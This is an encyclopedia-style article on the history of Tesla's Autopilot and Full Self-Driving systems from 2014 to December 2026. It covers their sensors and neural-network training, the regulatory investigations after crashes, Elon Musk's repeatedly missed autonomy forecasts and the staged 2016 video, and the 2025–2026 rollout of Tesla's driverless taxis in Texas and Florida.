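# Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: the technology and its missed autonomy forecasts, 2014 to 2026

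## Mobileye-based Autopilot and the first promises of full autonomy, 2014 to 2018

Tesla Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that the American electric-car maker Tesla has sold since 2014. It keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead while the driver supervises. Since 2016 Tesla has also sold a more ambitious package called Full Self-Driving, or FSD, promising that software updates would one day let the car drive without supervision. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has predicted nearly every year when this would happen, and most of his dates have passed without Tesla achieving it. Tesla has now kept part of the promise. By early December 2026, some of its taxis were carrying passengers with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. FSD in customers' own cars still needs an attentive driver.

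Engineers grade such systems on a scale from SAE International, an engineering body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches the road the whole time. At Level 4 the car needs no human so long as it stays within set limits, such as a mapped district or fair weather. At Level 5 it needs no human anywhere. (Level 3 sits in between: the car watches the road but can call the human back.)

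A car's automation level depends on who has to watch the road, however well the car drives. A car that needed human help only once in 10,000 miles would still be Level 2 if nobody could predict when it would need help, because the human would have to watch the whole time. Tesla's page for owners, *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, likewise states that the features need active supervision and do not make the car autonomous. As a Level 2 system improves, the driver has less to do, and people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites two decades of research on this weakness.

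### How the first Autopilot worked

Cars that Tesla built after September 2014 carried the first generation of Autopilot hardware, HW1, which consisted of one forward-facing camera, a forward radar, and ultrasonic sensors that detect nearby objects from sound echoes. The camera fed images to the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplied nearly two dozen carmakers.

*Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed an inquiry by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how Autopilot's parts worked together. The chip classified objects in the camera images using a large collection of images of the backs of vehicles. Cruise control then combined camera and radar data to determine whether there was a vehicle ahead in the same lane. If the lane was clear, the car held the speed the driver had chosen; if there was a slower vehicle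 ahead, it slowed to keep a gap measured in seconds. Autosteer used the camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors to detect lane markings and nearby objects, and it steered for the middle of the lane, using the car in front as an extra guide. The car operated at Level 1 automation with cruise control alone and at Level 2 when Autosteer was also on.

Tesla began selling Autopilot in October 2014, but owners did not get Autosteer until October 2015, through an over-the-air software update. The 2015 system could hold its lane and its distance on a highway, change lanes when the driver used the turn signal, and park itself. Musk had said in October 2014 that a Tesla would do 90 percent of its miles on Autopilot the next year, "for sure highway travel", and the highway part of that forecast came true on time. In June 2014 he had also been confident that within a year a Tesla would go from on-ramp to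 exit with no one touching the controls. Tesla did not release a feature for that kind of trip until October 2018, and the driver still had to confirm each lane change.

Autopilot checked whether the driver was paying attention by measuring small forces on the steering wheel. The NTSB found that above 45 mph, it allowed between one and five minutes without hands on the wheel before the first warning. Below 45 mph, it usually gave no warning. The owner's manual reserved Autosteer for highways with entry and exit ramps and required hands on the wheel at all times. The software enforced the hands-on rule only loosely and did not enforce the road restriction, so Autosteer worked almost anywhere it could detect lane markings.

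### The Florida crash

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a 2015 Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the divided highway in front of him. The car was doing 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, and neither Brown nor the car braked. It hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, and the impact tore off the roof and killed Brown.

The car's data gave the NTSB an unusually detailed record of the trip. Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes. During that time, it detected hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and the longest stretch without them lasted nearly six minutes. The system displayed seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes. Each time, Brown touched the wheel and the hands-off timer restarted. Given the sight lines, the two drivers had up to about ten seconds to see each other.

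Autopilot missed the truck because the trailer was side-on and crossing the car's path. The camera system was trained to recognise vehicles from behind, the radar was set up to detect objects moving in the same direction as the car, and automatic braking needed both sensors to agree. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its inquiry without finding a defect, because the system had worked as designed and none of the manufacturers it asked had cars that braked for crossing traffic. It also calculated that crashes that set off an airbag fell by almost 40 percent per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. That figure counts every mile the cars drove, with Autopilot on or off, so it is weak evidence about Autopilot itself.

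NTSB was more critical of Tesla than NHTSA had been. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield together with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let drivers disengage for long periods and use the system on roads it was not meant for. The two agencies' findings do not really conflict, since NHTSA examined whether the product worked as Tesla had built it to, while NTSB considered what uses the design allowed. By then, a September 2016 update had shortened the hands-off time at highway speed to two or three minutes and locked out drivers who ignored repeated warnings.

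### The break with Mobileye

In July 2016 Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, said that its work with Tesla would end with the EyeQ3 chip. Musk had insisted only seven months earlier that Tesla would stay with Mobileye (Korosec, 2016, *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*). Musk now said that Mobileye was slow because it had to support hundreds of models from older carmakers.

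By September the two companies were arguing in public. Shashua said Mobileye had left because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" with a system that could not handle every crash situation (Reuters, *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together*, 2016). Tesla said Mobileye had found out about Tesla's own vision software, tried to make Tesla drop it and pay more, and cut off future hardware when Tesla refused (Reuters, *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye*, 2016). Mobileye replied in a securities filing that it had objected to hands-free driving since May 2015, and that Musk had promised Autopilot would be hands-on but then released it with a hands-free mode.

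Reuters' *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling 'Hands-Free' Driving* (2016) notes that Reuters could not verify those exchanges. Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016) notes that the filing did not answer Tesla's most serious allegation, of pressure over the supply of chips. Both companies' accounts could well be true, since a supplier can worry about a customer's safety record and also about losing the customer. The Florida data support Mobileye's account only on the narrow point of hands-free driving.

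Whoever left whom, Tesla now needed its own software for the job Mobileye's chip had done.

### October 2016: the hardware claim and the video

On 19 October 2016 Tesla (2016) announced that every car leaving its factory had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" at a safety level well above that of a human driver. The new hardware, HW2, had eight cameras covering all sides of the car, twelve improved ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar, and a computer with more than 40 times the power of the old one, which ran Tesla's own neural network (software that learns from examples). It had no lidar, the laser sensor that Google and Ford were using. Musk told reporters on a call that the cars had Level 5 hardware but still needed software validation and regulatory approval (Fehrenbacher, 2016, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*).

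Tesla immediately began selling software it had not yet released. Enhanced Autopilot cost $5,000, and Full Self-Driving cost another $3,000. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla would not let owners use a driverless car to pick up Uber passengers and would let them carry riders only on a planned service called the Tesla Network.

No one could have tested the hardware claim when Tesla made it, because whether eight cameras and a given computer are enough to drive anywhere depends on the software, and nobody had written software that could. Tesla was forecasting how much computing an unsolved problem would take, and it sold that forecast as a feature of the car. The forecast did not hold up. After a later hardware change, Tesla still maintained that HW2 cars would become fully autonomous, Electrek reported. But in October 2018 Musk said in a tweet, reproduced by Teslarati, that FSD buyers would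 get a new computer free of charge. That amounted to saying that the 2016 computer was not enough. (In April 2026 Musk said the same of its replacement, HW3.) Tesla later removed the announcement from its website along with all its other blog posts from before 2019, according to Electrek's *Tesla deletes its blog post stating all cars have self-driving hardware*.

Tesla accompanied the announcement with a video of a Model X driving through city, suburban and highway traffic, stopping at a red light and pulling away on green. The caption reads, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Musk promoted the video on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself".

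In a July 2022 deposition, used as evidence in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, described how the company had made the 2016 video. Jin (2023), in *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, reported from the transcript that the system could not stop at red lights or move off at green ones, and that the Model X was not running on technology Tesla had deployed. The film relied on 3D mapping of a route chosen beforehand, according to *Tesla engineer testifies that 2016 video promoting self-driving was faked*, a summary of the Reuters reporting. Tesla was selling the ability to drive on unfamiliar streets, which is much harder than driving a single route with a detailed map. Fortune (2023) reported that the car made mistakes and hit a fence on test runs along the route.

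Elluswamy defended the video by saying it was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could have in 2016. That is a reasonable description of a concept film, but the caption and Musk's tweet were in the present tense, and neither mentioned the map or the fence.

The HW2 cars delivered that autumn were at first less capable than HW1 cars, even for buyers who had paid $8,000 extra toward full autonomy. Tesla acknowledged in the announcement that HW2 cars would temporarily lack automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control, all of which HW1 cars had. The first update to restore some of these features came around the new year, and Fortune (2017) cited reports that Autosteer would work only at low speed on clearly marked highways. HW2 cars caught up with HW1 cars in about March 2017, after five months.

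### The forecasts and their deadlines

Musk had begun to forecast full autonomy two years before HW2 existed. In October 2014 he thought that by 2023 people would be able to fall asleep in the car and wake up at their destination. A year later his dates had moved much closer. The main forecasts of 2015 to 2018, with the state of Tesla's technology when each fell due:

| Date | What Musk forecast | Due | What existed then |
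|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A car technically capable of full autonomy "in about three years" | October 2018 | Supervised highway driving, with lane changes that the driver had to confirm |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Lane keeping and cruise control, roughly the abilities of 2015 |
| January 2016 | An owner can summon a car from across the country "within two years" | January 2018 | Low-speed summoning from a parking space |
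| June 2016 | Autonomous driving is "basically solved"; complete autonomy in under two years | June 2018 | Level 2 lane keeping and cruise control |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | No such drive |
| February 2018 | The same drive in "three months, six months at the outside" | August 2018 | No such drive |
| March 2018 | Self-driving in "all modes of driving" by the end of the next year | End of 2019 | Supervised highway driving, now with optional automatic lane changes |
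| November 2018 | "I think we'll get to full self-driving next year" | End of 2019 | The same; steering on city streets reached its first testers in October 2020 |

Some of these forecasts were qualified. The October 2015 forecast covered only the technology, and in June 2016 Musk said regulators would need at least another year and billions of miles of data. The forecasts were still wrong, because in each case the technology wasn't ready and no regulator was holding up a finished system.

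The coast-to-coast drive is the clearest test of these early promises. Musk called it a goal, but one he felt "pretty good about", and in April 2017 he narrowed the date to November or December of that year. The drive needed only one car and one route, which Tesla could have mapped in advance. Tesla could also have put an employee behind the wheel for legal reasons, as it had in the video. Even so, the end of 2017 and then August 2018 passed without the drive taking place.

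In the spring of 2017, Musk predicted that people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, but he also acknowledged the difficulty. He said that making a car work 99.9 percent of the time was not the hard part, since nobody should fall asleep in a car that crashes once in a thousand trips. This is the gap between Level 2 and Level 4, and nothing Tesla released by the end of 2018 had begun to close it. The big new feature of that year, Navigate on Autopilot, drove the car from on-ramp to off-ramp under supervision and was part of the $5,000 package. People who had paid another $3,000 for Full Self-Driving were still waiting for it. In October 2018, a few weeks before Musk forecast full self-driving for "next year", Tesla took that option off its website because, he said, it was "causing too much confusion".

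## Fleet data, camera-only driving and the FSD Beta, 2019 to mid-2023

Tesla put Full Self-Driving back on sale in early 2019. By April it cost $5,000, although it still couldn't steer on city streets. On 22 April Musk and his engineers held an "Autonomy Day" to explain to investors how they would add that ability. They presented a new computer and a way of learning from customers' cars, and they argued at length that lidar was a waste of money.

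The computer was HW3, which Tesla had begun installing about a month earlier. It had two chips of Tesla's own design and could perform 144 trillion operations a second, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). In Tesla's early tests it processed images 21 times as fast as the old computer. The second chip was a full backup in case the other failed, New Atlas reported. (By 2021 Tesla was also using it for extra computing, which presumably left less in reserve.)

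Musk told the investors, "All you need to do is improve the software." Tesla had made the same claim about its 2016 computer, and it proved wrong for both that computer and HW3.

### How Tesla learned from its customers' cars

A neural network does worst on things that were rare in its labelled training examples. Musk argued that Tesla's great advantage was its fleet, which would reach 500,000 eight-camera cars by mid-2019. With that many cars on the road, even rare events happen somewhere every day.

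*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarises a February 2020 talk in which Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company used customers' cars to improve Autopilot's detection of stop signs half hidden by leaves. Engineers could tell that Autopilot had trouble with these signs because the box the software drew around them kept flickering. They trained a rough detector on the images they already had and sent it to customers' cars to collect similar ones. The cars returned tens of thousands of new images, which the engineers used to make the detector more accurate before adding it to the main driving software.

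Tesla also tests new networks in customers' cars in what it calls shadow mode, where the network makes predictions but controls nothing. Tesla then compares those predictions with the old network's output, the radar data and what the driver did, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), which reported on a talk Karpathy gave in June 2021. Engineers correct the errors they find, add more examples of the same kind, retrain the network and send it out again.

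That talk described how Tesla taught its cars to drive without radar, which took seven trips around the loop. Over four months, Tesla's engineers developed more than 200 triggers, which were conditions for flagging a clip to examine. One trigger fired when the camera and radar readings didn't match, and another when the car entered or left a tunnel. This produced a million ten-second clips containing six billion labelled objects. Large networks on Tesla's own computers did most of the labelling. Because they worked on stored video, they could use later frames to check how far away a car had been. People then corrected the labels.

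At its first AI Day, in August 2021, Tesla gave larger totals for the same project: 2.5 million clips and more than ten billion labels, according to the transcript by pharath. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the work on planning and automatic labelling, described a truck that dumped snow in front of a Tesla, after which the network lost track of the car ahead. Tesla collected similar scenes from its fleet and labelled 10,000 clips within a week. Elluswamy said this would have taken several months by hand, even though Tesla employed more than 1,000 labellers.

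The loop depends on somebody knowing what to look for. When an audience member asked Karpathy whether software could write the triggers, he doubted it, because a person has to realise that tunnels are a problem before anyone can write a trigger for them. Comparing the network with the driver will catch some unexpected failures, but the loop is much better at fixing known kinds of failure than at finding new ones.

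Tesla's training system grew very quickly. In 2021, Karpathy's training cluster had 5,760 Nvidia processors, according to *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, which Shapiro wrote for Nvidia, the company that sold them. By the second AI Day, in autumn 2022, Tesla had 14,000 processors and the system was handling nearly half a million videos a day, Digital Trends reported. Tesla had also trained more than 75,000 networks in a year. These numbers all measure effort, and Tesla published no regular count of how often FSD drivers had to intervene, which outsiders could have used to judge far better whether the effort was working.

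### From eight cameras to one picture

When Karpathy joined Tesla in 2017, the software analysed each camera image separately. It soon had to perform many tasks, such as finding cars, lane lines, traffic lights and kerbs, and running a complete network for each would have been too slow. Tesla therefore built one network that extracted general features from an image and branched into "heads", one per task. Engineers could retrain the traffic-light head, for example, without having to retest the others.

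This approach failed when Tesla tried to have cars drive themselves across parking lots to their owners. A kerb that looked right in each camera image became badly bent when the software projected it onto the ground, because a small error in estimated distance moves a point a long way. Large vehicles were also a problem, because one truck could span the views of five of the eight cameras. No camera saw all of it, so engineers had to combine the pieces with hand-written code.

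Tesla responded by feeding all eight images into one network that produced a single three-dimensional picture, which the engineers called "vector space". The network learned which parts of which images were relevant to each spot on the ground around the car. Tesla then added memory. The network stored a record of the scene every few hundredths of a second, so that it could keep track of a car that passed behind another. It also stored a record each time the car had travelled a set distance, so that after a long wait at a red light it would still have the arrow painted on the road 50 metres back.

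The network still had to recognise an object before the car could avoid it. Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, gave the example of a pickup truck that looked like a fence. The software classed it as a truck while it was moving, but after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes, the network for moving objects stopped counting it as a moving object. Tesla's system for stationary obstacles did not cover trucks.

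Tesla's occupancy network avoids this problem by dividing the space around the car into small blocks and estimating the probability that each one is occupied, so the car doesn't have to identify an object to avoid hitting it. The network also estimates how the occupied blocks are moving, so the car does not brake for a vehicle that will be gone by the time it gets there. The network could run 100 times a second, faster than the cameras took pictures.

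A separate planner, much of which was still hand-written software, then chose the path. In one example from AI Day 2021, the car had to change lanes twice before a left turn. The planner simulated thousands of manoeuvres. One changed lanes early but braked harshly, while another overtook the neighbouring cars and risked missing the turn. The planner scored each manoeuvre using engineers' rules for safety, comfort and making the turn, then smoothed the winning path. It also ran the same calculation for nearby vehicles to predict which would give way on a narrow street.

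Elluswamy said this would be hard to scale to messier traffic, such as the traffic where he grew up, and showed why with a parking problem. A standard search examined 400,000 possible steps before it found the space, while a search guided by a neural network needed 288. Tesla went much further after mid-2023, when it replaced most of the hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network.

### The argument over sensors

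The day after Autonomy Day, Tesla included radar in a tweeted list of the hardware "necessary for full self-driving", which Smart Cities Dive reproduced. Two years later, in May 2021, Tesla announced that it was removing radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in North America, and it lost a safety recognition from NHTSA as a result, according to The Next Web's *We have Tesla's new supercomputer to blame for its Autopilot tech switch* (2021).

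Karpathy's explanation was that the cameras had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was now mostly adding noise. In a video shown at AI Day, the camera network's speed estimates nearly matched the radar's. Torque News' *Tesla Vision Puts It in the Pole Position for Full Self-Driving* pointed out a practical difficulty with using both sensors, which is deciding which one to believe when they disagree.

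Disagreement between sensors is a problem, but it is also useful because it shows that one of them is wrong. Tesla's engineers used conflicts between camera and radar to find errors in their network. They also used radar data to check the labels that the network learned from.

Tesla's case against lidar was older and broader. Musk called it "a fool's errand" and predicted that every rival would drop it. People drive with their eyes, and road builders design signs, markings and traffic lights to be seen. Lidar can't read a sign, so a car that carries it still needs good vision, and Musk thought good vision would make the lidar worthless. Cost also mattered. Miller estimates in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that in 2019 a car from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, against perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's equipment.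 Tesla could put cheap sensors in every car it sold and use those cars to collect data.

The main argument against camera-only driving is about rare failures. Marc Pollefeys, a computer-vision professor at ETH Zurich, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* in July 2021 that three different sensors would almost never make the same mistake at once. Lidar also measures distance directly, whereas a camera-based network has to infer it. Leaf Jiang, whose company makes a rival camera system, said that an adult 50 metres away and a child 25 metres away can look much the same in a picture. Kilian Weinberger of Cornell thought that dropping radar made sense and that cameras had closed much of the gap with lidar, but he expected each addition of data to help less than the last, since some situations happen only once.

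Miller adds that cameras perform poorly in glare and darkness, that people use hearing as well as sight, and that human drivers are a poor standard to aim for. The price of lidar also fell from about $75,000 a unit in 2007 to around $500 by 2020 for some models at production volumes. His crash evidence is weaker because he cites the 2016 Florida crash and a similar one in 2019 as failures of vision-only driving, but both cars had radar.

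Detailed maps are a separate question from lidar, though Karpathy tended to argue against both together. He said that a company using lidar has to scan every street in advance, mark each lane and traffic light, and keep the map up to date, which he called "unscalable". Musk objected that a car that needs such a map will fail when the road changes, and a car that can handle the change doesn't need the map. Pollefeys replied that a map lets the car concentrate on whatever doesn't match it. Musk's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a car can benefit from a map most of the time and still cope when the map is wrong.

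Musk was equally scornful of driving only in selected areas: "If you need a geofenced area, you don't have real self-driving." Waymo accepted that limit and opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, the same month that Tesla released FSD Beta to its first testers. Tesla was trying to solve a harder problem, driving nearly anywhere, and for years it had no driverless service at all. (Its own driverless taxis, when they came, ran inside geofences.)

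Later evidence in the dispute is more specific. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond to it properly. Electrek reported that the agency later upgraded the case, which covers 3.2 million cars, nine crashes and one death, to the stage that usually comes before a recall. Critics had expected cameras to struggle in conditions such as sun glare and fog. Nine crashes can't show how often lidar would have helped, but they make it harder to argue that extra sensors would add nothing.

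### The FSD Beta

Tesla released FSD Beta to a small group of testers on 20 October 2020, the date Musk had named. For the first time, customers' cars could attempt a whole trip, including traffic lights, junctions and left turns across oncoming traffic, with the driver ready to take over. Performance varied considerably. After the version 9 update in July 2021, owners posted videos of cars lurching into highways and failing to detect concrete pillars in the road.

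About 60,000 customers had the software by January 2022. Elluswamy put the number at around 100,000 that June, and it had reached 160,000 by the autumn, according to 42HOW (2022). At first Tesla admitted only owners whose driving had earned a high safety score. In November 2022 it dropped that condition and opened the software to everyone in North America who had bought the package, which then cost $15,000. Elluswamy said that roughly 400,000 cars had the software by June 2023.

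In February 2023, Tesla recalled all cars that had FSD Beta or were waiting to receive it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) puts the number at 362,758. NHTSA had pressed for the recall because FSD Beta could drive unsafely around intersections and did not always follow speed limits, Fortune (2023) reported. The agency's tests had found "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety", though Tesla said it knew of no deaths or injuries, according to Michigan Public (2023). The remedy was a software update, so no car had to go to a garage. In its letter to owners, *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*, Tesla described FSD Beta as a Level 2 driver-support feature.

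US regulators counted 60 crashes and one death involving FSD Beta between August 2022 and August 2023. Those figures don't show whether the software was safer or more dangerous than an ordinary driver, because they don't account for the miles driven or the times a human stepped in. NHTSA learned more from its wider inquiry into Autopilot, in which it reviewed 956 crashes. Many of these involved hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. When NHTSA closed the case, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. The 2016 Florida crash had already exposed the same weakness.

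### The forecasts of 2019 to 2023

Musk's forecasts became more definite in these years. In February 2019 he said that Tesla would have the technology for a fully self-driving car by the end of the year, though regulators might delay its release (Newcomb, 2019, *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up*). At Autonomy Day he forecast that the software would be feature complete in 2019, that Tesla would be confident by about the second quarter of 2020 that nobody had to pay attention, and that regulators somewhere would agree by the end of 2020. He also promised "over a million robotaxis" (Mahoney, 2019, *Tesla says one million robotaxis will be on roads next year*).

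| Date | What Musk forecast | Due | What existed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | "Feature complete — full self-driving — this year"; "That is not a question mark" | End of 2019 | Supervised highway driving; no steering on city streets |
| April 2019 | "Next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | No robotaxis |
| July 2020 | "Basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | End of 2020 | FSD Beta, at Level 2, with a small group of testers |
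| January 2021 | "Highly confident" that the car will drive itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | FSD Beta, supervised, in tens of thousands of cars |
| April 2022 | Cameras and neural networks that match or exceed humans: "I think we will achieve that this year" | End of 2022 | FSD Beta, supervised, open to all North American buyers |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy looks likely to happen "this year" | End of 2023 | FSD Beta, still at Level 2 |
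| July 2023 | Full self-driving, "maybe what you would call four or five", later this year | End of 2023 | The same |

Hudson Labs (2026), which tracks Musk's predictions about Tesla, marks the 2019 "feature complete" forecast as a miss because FSD still needed supervision. That may be a little harsh, since Musk treated having all the features and being able to trust them as separate stages. By that looser definition, FSD Beta was feature complete in October 2020, about ten months late and for very few people. The forecast of a million robotaxis was a miss on any reading. Musk was more accurate when he predicted releases of supervised software. In August 2022 he hoped to have self-driving in wide release in the United States by the end of the year, and the November expansion of FSD Beta met that date if a supervised system counts.

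Tesla's staff were more cautious with regulators. In December 2020 a company lawyer told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that even the finished version of city-street driving would be a Level 2 feature. The following March, officials asked Tesla about Musk's claim that its cars would reach Level 5 within the year. According to the department's memo of the call, CJ Moore, a senior Autopilot engineer, said that Musk's tweet did "not match engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. The Tesla team said that Musk was extrapolating from recent rates of improvement, and that they could not say whether the cars would reach Level 5 at those rates by the end of 2021. They thought a higher level of automation would require roughly one or two million miles between driver interventions.

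Tesla had a reason to describe the system modestly, because a Level 2 system did not need California's permit for testing autonomous cars. But the engineers described the product accurately, unlike Musk, who had just told investors that he was "highly confident" about 2021.

On an earnings call in July 2023, Musk gave an explanation close to the engineers'. He said each new version of FSD improved quickly at first, in what looked like a straight line, and then the gains levelled off. He had kept extrapolating from the early gains. He called himself "the boy who cried FSD" and admitted, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." On the same call he predicted that FSD would be better than a human driver by the end of the year.

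## End-to-end networks and the first driverless rides, late 2023 to December 2026

Tesla was rebuilding the FSD software in 2023, while Musk was conceding that its progress kept levelling off. Until then, neural networks had mostly identified what was around the car, and engineers had written most of the rules for how the car should respond. Version 12, which went to employees in late 2023 and to the first public testers in January 2024, removed most of those rules. Its release notes, reproduced by Drive Tesla Canada, describe a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets.

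An end-to-end network turns camera images into driving commands. During training, software compares the network's output with what a human driver did in the same situation and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. The adjustment runs from the controls back to the camera input, as Ashok Elluswamy explained in a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. The parts of the network that interpret images therefore learn whatever helps the car drive well. Under the old system, they learned to label objects correctly, whether or not a label mattered to the next manoeuvre.

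Elluswamy's main argument for the change was that drivers make many small judgements that are hard to write as rules. A driver who meets a large puddle might go through it or swing briefly into an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would need one rule to weigh the splash against the risk, another for a pothole, and another for a dog that might be about to cross. Human driving clips already contain thousands of these decisions.

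The drawback of an end-to-end network is that it is harder to inspect. Elluswamy told a conference that Tesla had originally divided the software into explicit modules because faults were much easier to find that way, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. When the old planner made a bad choice, an engineer could find the score or rule responsible and change it. With an end-to-end network, the engineer has to change the training, which can make the network worse at something else. Tesla has built tools that make failures easier to find, including one that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions and a simulator that generates realistic video in response to what the car does, but they can't show that no failures remain.

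Tesla argued in *Article 39*, a safety submission for European approval, that a network that learns by imitating people doesn't fit regulations written for rule-based systems. It asked for several exemptions, including one that would let FSD exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. Good human drivers probably do this too. Tesla supported the request with 708 European samples in which FSD was over the limit, and reported that in 98 percent of the high-speed cases FSD went no faster than the median car nearby.

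Waymo also trains its software end to end, but in separate parts. One part combines camera and lidar data to locate each object, another interprets the scene as a whole, and a third chooses what to do. Engineers can check the list of objects separately from the driving. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single large network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Dolgov competes with Tesla, and according to the article, both companies probably exaggerate how different their systems are.

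### Versions 13 to 15 and the end of the road for HW3

Version 13 reached customers in December 2024 and could start from a parking space, reverse, and park at the end of the trip. Version 14 followed most of a year later with a larger network. Tesla also added reinforcement learning, which trains the network using scores for how drives turn out. This lets the car practise situations that few human drivers record, instead of learning only what people did in the clips.

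Tesla began sending version 15 to a first group of North American customers on 21 November 2026, with a wider release planned for December. Musk described it as a complete overhaul with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as its predecessor. Tesla trained the version's new component for interpreting images on millions of internet videos, and also uses the component in its taxis and humanoid robot. The car also learns from the routes other Teslas took at the start and end of a trip.

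Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, when a human has to step in to prevent something serious, but it gave no baseline, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, cites an estimate by Electrek that the improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which implies about 2,000 miles for the previous version. That would be a very large gain, but 50,000 miles would still be well short of the one or two million that Tesla's engineers told California officials in 2021 they would want before moving to a higher level of automation.

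Larger networks need faster computers, and in April 2026 Musk admitted that cars with HW3 could not drive unsupervised. Tesla installed HW3 from 2019 until 2023, and Musk told investors at the start that those cars needed only better software. The Cybercab, Tesla's newest taxi, runs on a modified HW4 computer that Tesla doesn't put in customers' cars.

Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD users worldwide by December 2026, all of whom still had to watch the road. The user figure comes from 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's shareholder meeting.

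### Robotaxi

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, with a safety monitor in every car. The passengers were invited guests, mostly people who already promoted Tesla or its shares. Many posted videos of smooth rides, but others filmed cars entering the wrong lane, braking for no reason and letting passengers out in the middle of junctions. NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the launch. Fortune (2025) reported that, a month later, the fleet still had about ten cars and had driven no unsupervised miles.

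The service then grew in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area opens, with a safety driver in every car |
| 22 January 2026 | Some Austin cars begin carrying passengers with no employee on board |
| 18 April 2026 | Driverless service in Dallas and Houston |
| July 2026 | Driverless service in Miami, Orlando and Tampa |
| Early September 2026 | Paid Cybercab rides in Austin |
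| November 2026 | Driverless service in Fort Worth and San Antonio; round-the-clock operation in all eight areas; Cybercabs in Dallas |

The January 2026 rides were the first in which Tesla carried the public in the way Musk had been forecasting for a decade. They were Level 4 rides because the cars stayed inside a geofence. Austin's geofenced zone covers about 690 square miles, while Orlando's and Tampa's cover about 25 each. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the taxis kept to slower routes, largely stayed off highways and avoided the harder parts of town.

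The Bay Area service still uses safety drivers. California requires a company to report data once it goes beyond Level 2, and Lambert says Tesla keeps the drivers because it is unwilling to report that data.

In the cities with driverless service, Tesla staff still move stuck vehicles remotely, Musk told shareholders in December, and the software that would let private owners do this isn't finished. A stuck Cybercab is especially hard to move because it has no steering wheel. Austin's fire department worried that one could block a street, and its firefighters have trained to move the car using the touchscreen.

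### Miles, cars and Waymo

In July 2026 Elluswamy said Tesla's cars had driven more than 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Accounts of Tesla's total in October range from nearly 2 million to 3.3 million miles. By the shareholder meeting on 3 December the total was over 10 million, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), which notes that nobody had audited the figure.

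The last increase, from 3.3 million to 10 million miles in about six weeks, required some 155,000 miles a day. Texas had registered 811 Tesla robotaxis on 21 October and 1,958 by 4 December (1,224 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys). If the Texas cars drove all those miles, each registered car would have had to average around 110 miles a day. Taxis that run around the clock can do that, but nearly all the registered cars would have had to be in service, unless the Florida cars drove a good share of the miles.

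Registration means that Texas has authorised a car to operate without a driver, but it doesn't show whether the car is carrying passengers, testing or sitting in a lot. Early Cybercab passengers complained of long waits, which would be surprising if hundreds of idle cars were available. The registry does show how quickly Tesla can build robotaxis. On 10 November Tesla overtook Waymo in Texas, with 1,302 registered vehicles to Waymo's 1,297.

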